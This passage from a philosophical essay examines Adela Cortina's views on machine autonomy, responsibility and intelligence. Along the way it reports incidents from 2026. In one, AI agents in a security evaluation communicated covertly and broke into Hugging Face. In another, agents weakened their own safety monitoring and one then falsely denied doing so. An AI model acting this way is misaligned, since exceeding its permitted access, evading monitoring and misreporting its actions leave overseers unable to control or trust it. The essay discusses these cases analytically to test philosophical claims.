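Cortina concludes that if machines are not autonomous, they can't be responsible, so somebody else must be. She told Pascual that algorithms supply results rather than take decisions, and that a person must answer for the final decision. In 2026 she described how tempting it is to avoid responsibility for decisions about people by leaving those decisions to algorithms.

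Cortina therefore dislikes phrases such as "autonomous vehicle". She thinks they direct attention away from the people who caused the harm, and that investigators should trace what a machine did back to those people. Villarreal also reports that stories attributing autonomous capacities to technology are spreading.

Weapons are her hardest example. Critics of "killer robots" say that it offends human dignity for a machine to distinguish combatants from civilians and attack. Cortina answers that these weapons are no more autonomous than anti-personnel landmines, and that the controversy loses its force once we realise this. The comparison illustrates her point about independence well, because a mine explodes without anyone operating it, yet nobody blames the mine.

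But the comparison doesn't make the controversy less serious. Most of the world's states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. A weapon can therefore be intolerable without being autonomous in Kant's sense. The comparison also overlooks predictability. A soldier who lays a mine knows what it will do when someone steps on it, while an officer who sends out a weapon that selects its own targets knows much less, and may truthfully say that he neither intended nor expected the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The gap makes it harder to identify the person responsible, though it doesn't make the machine responsible.

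### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 tests her view. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates such systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

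Cortina would presumably object to the word "motive". She would say that the agents had a great deal of functional autonomy but were no more to blame than a car. The lawsuit fits this view, since California is suing the company and not its software.

Her formula that algorithms give results and people decide is less helpful. It is false as a description of what happened, because no person received a recommendation to attack Hugging Face and approved it. It can still be read as a demand that somebody should have been in a position to stop the agents. People did decide whether to run the evaluation, how to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them. California's allegation concerns decisions of that sort. A company can be at fault for harm that nobody there chose, if people there should have foreseen it.

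So her principle still holds in this case, provided that people can be held responsible for what they should have foreseen. If the agents had done something that no competent engineer could have predicted, the act could still be traced to OpenAI, but it would be much harder to say what anyone there had done wrong. Tracing the act through the agents' messages also has limits, because the reasons models give often omit what actually influenced their behavior.

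The defendant, OpenAI, is itself a legal person. It has no conscience or moral sense, but California can sue it because the law long ago decided to treat companies as persons for such purposes. That counts against Cortina's suspicion of the word, but it also supports the worry that Rius reported in 2018. If each of the 700 agents had been an electronic person, OpenAI could have argued that the state should instead sue the agents, which own nothing.

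### Robots that decide with nobody near

In the October 2024 interview, Cortina told Pascual that algorithms don't take decisions. But when he next asked whether it makes sense to speak of machine ethics, she said she found it very interesting that engineers might build ethical codes into the algorithms that drive vehicles or into robots that look after old people, so that they could take decisions without a human always nearby.

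It may be a slip of the tongue, since it's easy to use human verbs for machines, though she often warns against it. A more charitable reading is that the robot "decides" only in the functional sense, while the people who choose its code decide in the full sense. Her 2026 lecture supports this reading. In it, Cortina says it is important to build cars and lethal machines along ethical lines precisely because they are not responsible for what they do. Machine ethics would then be a branch of human ethics concerned with design. In 2019 she had asked whether putting values into a car's circuits gives it an ethics, and on this reading it does not.

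That resolves the contradiction in what she says, but there is still one in her rules. In 2019 Cortina said that a human being must always make the final decision and give reasons for it if necessary. A care robot might be alone with a man of 86 who refuses his heart tablets at two in the morning. Whether it leaves him alone, tries again in an hour or rings his daughter, no human being makes the final decision about him that night. Someone at the manufacturer decided months earlier what the robot should do when patients refuse tablets. Cortina can either accept that arrangement or insist on her rule, and in the interview she seems to accept the arrangement.

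Cortina could keep both if she said which decisions people may settle in advance. The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, a leading figure in machine ethics, partly does this in *Catrin Misselhorn* (2026), an interview with the Argentine newspaper Perfil. She holds that letting machines make moral decisions may be acceptable in some fields and not in others. If engineers did program machines to make life-and-death decisions, she says, the state should define the algorithms, and even the state could not choose principles that involve sacrificing innocent people. In the case of the man and his tablets, a distinction like hers might let the robot wait an hour but require it to call someone if his life were in danger.

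## Intelligence and communication: how her answer changed from 2024 to 2026

Since 2019 Cortina has denied in much the same words that machines are autonomous, but she has changed her mind about whether they are intelligent. In October 2024 she told Pascual that there were "special" artificial intelligences, which do certain tasks very well and sometimes better than people. Two years later, in Cartagena, she said that AI "is not intelligent". This change is the opposite of what one might expect, because AI systems became far more capable in between.

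### The wording, date by date

Cortina's starting point was her May 2019 definition of intelligence, broadly, as the capacity to pursue goals, plan, foresee the consequences of actions and use tools, which she shortened to solving problems with instruments. A chess computer is intelligent by that definition, and her main example of special intelligence was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. She said general intelligence was typically human and required a body.

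Cortina's book of October 2024 repeats the definition almost word for word, though she now offers it as a minimal starting point for discussion. She already had doubts about calling machines intelligent, since in the first chapter she writes of "supposedly intelligent" machines. Her answer to Pascual that month follows the book's classification.

In her lecture of February 2025, Cortina says that one should speak of "intelligences" in the plural, including those of animals and plants, and even the Earth's if one accepts the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the planet as a self-regulating whole. She had already said this in 2019 and in the book, but in 2025 she puts more stress on simulation. She quotes the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and concludes that AI systems only act "as if" they were intelligent.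 Later in the lecture she says that they have a special intelligence, limited to one area, so she was still using both descriptions.

In February 2026, Cortina changed her view and said that AI is artificial but is not intelligence. She had previously held that only general intelligence requires a body, but she now held that intelligence of any kind requires a biological one. She also redefined intelligence as deciding which problems are worth solving, more than solving them as an engineer does. This definition excludes Deep Blue, which her earlier one counted as intelligent.

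In Cartagena in October 2026, Cortina mostly changed her emphasis. After her remark that AI cannot define worthwhile ends "because it is not intelligent", the polytechnic's text, *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad*, paraphrases her as reserving intelligence for human beings. If she said exactly that, she no longer considered animals and plants intelligent. The paraphrase may have omitted the word "general", because in February she had said that there is, for now, no *general* intelligence except the human kind. But her new definition also comes close to limiting intelligence to humans, since a plant doesn't decide which problems deserve attention.

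If intelligence is the ability to decide what is worth pursuing, the Cartagena quotation is also circular, because it explains AI's inability to decide this by its lack of intelligence. Cortina needs a separate reason for denying that AI is intelligent, and the February lecture offers two: AI has no biological body, and language models predict words without understanding them.

### Crawford, Floridi and the unfortunate label

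The February 2026 lecture marked the seventieth anniversary of the term "artificial intelligence", which Cortina calls unfortunate at the very least. She begins with Kate Crawford's remark that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, and disputes the claim that it is not artificial. Crawford makes that claim because AI exists in material form, made of natural resources, fuel, labour, infrastructure and classifications. Cortina denies that AI itself is material.

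Cortina is right that AI is artificial, but she doesn't need to claim that it isn't material. A bridge is material, and it is artificial because people made it. Crawford's list of labour and infrastructure helps to show that people made AI too. Cortina's claim that AI isn't material is also hard to defend, since a language model does nothing until it runs on physical chips.

She ends up accepting the second half of Crawford's claim, though for different reasons. Crawford says that AI systems can discern nothing without extensive training. Cortina draws on the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that AI is a form of agency without intelligence. Agency here means that a system, once programmed, can act by itself and modify its program as it learns, although it has no consciousness or moral sense. Floridi's *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence") came out in Spanish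 in 2026, a year after the Italian original.

In Floridi's view, AI succeeds where people have arranged the surroundings so that success needs no understanding. One of his examples elsewhere is the dishwasher, which cleans plates well because engineers have built a closed box in which hot water, detergent and a timer are enough. Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks whose results can be checked and on open-ended ones.

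The thesis gets harder to hold as machines can do more tasks. Few people would object to the claim that washing plates takes no intelligence. But if a machine can also write software, forecast elections and prove theorems, Floridi has to say that none of these takes intelligence either, although we would normally consider a person who did them very intelligent. He can say so consistently, but "intelligence" then means something narrower than it does in ordinary speech, probably closer to understanding or consciousness.

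### The dispute with Coeckelbergh and Gunkel

Cortina's main opponents in the lecture are the philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel. Their book *Communicative AI* (2025) presents large language models as an opportunity to question the nature of language.

As Cortina reports it, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that language models fit neither side of the division between persons and things, which has held for 2,000 years. The models aren't persons, but they're unlike other things because they talk to us and we can't distinguish their use of language from a human's. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel conclude that humans have lost their monopoly on communication, and their book shows a tombstone for "logocentrism" marked RIP.

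Cortina takes this as an attack on Aristotle, who wrote that animals have a voice to signal pain and pleasure, while only humans have *logos*, the speech and reason with which they deliberate about what is just. She objects that the two authors waver. In one place they write that machines *seem* to possess logos, and in another they state that the models talk to us. If the models really do talk to us, she says, there should be moral and legal consequences, and the authors ought to explain how we should treat the models.

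She adds that language models are not the first things to blur the line. Philosophers and lawmakers blurred it long ago for animals, and she notes that some Latin American constitutions recognise rights of lakes and rivers. This answers the claim of novelty well, but it weakens one of her own inferences. She says that language models can't be valid interlocutors and then calls them instruments. A river can't be an interlocutor either, yet she has just cited rivers as an example of what the law no longer treats as mere things.

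Cortina may also mean something different by "logocentrism" than Coeckelbergh and Gunkel do. *Does Writing have a Future?*, an essay on language models, defines it as the Western tradition that regards words as the expression of an external reality. Cortina uses it for the belief that only humans have logos. If Coeckelbergh and Gunkel use the essay's definition, as their interest in the nature of language suggests, she could accept much of what they say. She could agree that words get their meaning largely from other words and still hold that only humans use them to deliberate about justice.

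### Does intelligence need a biological body?

Cortina's argument from the body goes back to the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols and send back answers that convince them he understands. He doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer manipulating symbols doesn't either. Cortina adds that people give symbols meaning through their bodies, which also provide common sense, values and emotions.

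Critics of language models often use chairs as an example when arguing that models don't understand words. *Does Writing have a Future?* quotes one who says that a model doesn't understand the word "chair" because it has never seen or felt one. The essay dismisses this as "good old fashioned logocentric thinking" but doesn't answer the objection.

A better answer is that people learn a lot from words alone. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that red clashes with some shades of pink and that a red light means stop. Her case differs from a language model's because she has other senses, but it shows that someone can use a word competently without the experience that seems to give it its meaning. If contact with chairs is what matters, a robot with cameras and pressure sensors has some, and nothing in the argument about chairs explains why its body would have to be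 made of cells rather than metal.

Cortina could argue instead that a living body has to keep itself alive, so things can go well or badly for it. This would connect biology with values and emotions, which a being might need to care about anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom she cites in the 2026 lecture, thinks consciousness may well depend on life. But he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so while his view would help her argue that nothing matters to a language model, it gives her no reason to say the model isn't intelligent.

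Her claim about common sense has held up less well. In the book, Cortina quotes the political theorist John Keane, who says that programmers have not yet devised algorithms that capture people's deep reserves of common sense. This may still be true of rules written by hand. But language models pick up common sense indirectly, from billions of sentences by people who have bodies, and can predict that a full bowl of soup will spill if someone runs upstairs with it. They also make mistakes that a child wouldn't. Even so, much of what people learn through their bodies seems to be preserved in their writing.

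### Predicting the next word

Her second reason is based on how language models work. She says some authors call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together from statistical patterns without reference to meaning. Cortina explains that ChatGPT calculates how probable each word is after the ones before it, and seems original because it doesn't always choose the most probable. She thinks it understands nothing it says and has no communicative intention. She also quotes the science journalist Javier Sampedro, who writes that such models create an illusion of knowledge.

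Cortina's description of the mechanism is roughly right. A model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, the program picks one, and the process repeats. But she is wrong to say that the parrots "function randomly". The final pick is partly random, but the probabilities depend on everything written so far. To give a high probability to the right digits after "4,817 × 36 =", a model must do something equivalent to multiplying if the calculation wasn't in its training data. The fact that a model predicts words therefore doesn't settle how it computes its predictions.

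AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against the parrot description. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent of a matrix with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks a proof step by step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

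A model that writes a proof nobody has written before can't be parroting it, and fluent prose doesn't help a proof pass the checks in Lean. So the "illusion of knowledge" is a poor account of what these models do in mathematics. Searle's argument still holds, because Lean checks proofs by manipulating symbols and presumably understands nothing. His argument applies to any program, however capable, so no achievement could refute it. For the same reason, it can't show what programs will be unable to do, and Cortina needs more than Searle if she wants to infer practical limits from their lack of understanding.

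Intention is harder to test. Cortina closed her 2025 lecture with a poem by Rudyard Kipling in which the machines say that they are not built to comprehend a lie, and she said his warning also holds for today's machines. In October 2026 ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Cortina defines a lie as requiring the intention to deceive, which a false denial alone doesn't prove. But the case makes it harder to share her certainty that a model has no intention of any kind.

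### Which problems are worth solving?

The distinction between means and ends runs through Cortina's whole philosophy, and she gave the lecture months before that autumn's run of proofs. It would therefore be unfair to suspect her of redefining intelligence because machines had become good at solving problems. But she doesn't keep to the new definition. At the end of the same lecture, she recalls Kant's remark that even a people of devils, without moral feeling, would prefer peace to war, provided they had intelligence. The devils' intelligence is skill in pursuing their own advantage, which is much closer to the definition she had used since 2019.

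"Deciding which problems are worth solving" is also ambiguous. It can mean choosing how to pursue a given goal, as when a doctor who wants to cure a patient decides, well or badly, which test to order first. It can also mean choosing the goal itself, as when a health minister has to choose between a cancer hospital and clean water for villages.

The mathematical results involve neither kind of choice. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People had decided that these problems were worth solving, in some cases decades earlier. The results would have counted as intelligence under Cortina's old definition, but they are irrelevant to her new one.

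Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests something closer to the doctor's choice. They gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which the models designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing the next experiment means deciding which small problem deserves attention, so a machine can already do part of what Cortina calls intelligence, at least when someone else has set the overall task.

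Epoch AI, a research group, reported weaker results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of six recent models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This supports Cortina's position, because recognising which results matter is close to what she has in mind. But Epoch had set the tasks, so its result also concerns judgement within a given goal, and models may well improve at that.

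Neither study addresses the minister's choice. A language model asked what humanity should do first will very likely mention hunger and extreme poverty, as Cortina does, so she can't mean that AI is unable to produce a sensible list. She may mean that the model doesn't care about the list, which no benchmark measures. Or she may mean that it has no right to decide. Discourse ethics gives her a good reason to say this, because it requires norms to have the agreement of those affected. That reason would apply even to a machine much more intelligent than any of us, so it doesn't depend on the claim that AI "is not intelligent", and she would do better to state it without that claim.

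### Is there no scientific basis for general AI?

Cortina says that companies promise general AI without a sufficient scientific basis, and whether she is right depends on what they are promising. If it is a machine with consciousness and intentions, none of the evidence above shows that one is coming. But she also defines general intelligence as the ability to solve general problems, and on that definition the evidence now counts against her. In February 2025 she said that intelligent systems are competent only in a specific area. This was true of Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but at the time of her remark a single language model could already draft a contract, correct a program and explain a poem.

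OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. These figures give forecasters some basis for reasoning, though they don't establish that a machine will match people at everything, or when. "Without sufficient scientific basis" is therefore now too sweeping for the promise of broad competence, though it may still fit a promise that gives a date.

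Her suspicion of interested parties is harder to dismiss, because the companies hold much of the best evidence. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Cortina asks companies to tell the public what AI can be expected to do, as far as science allows, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.
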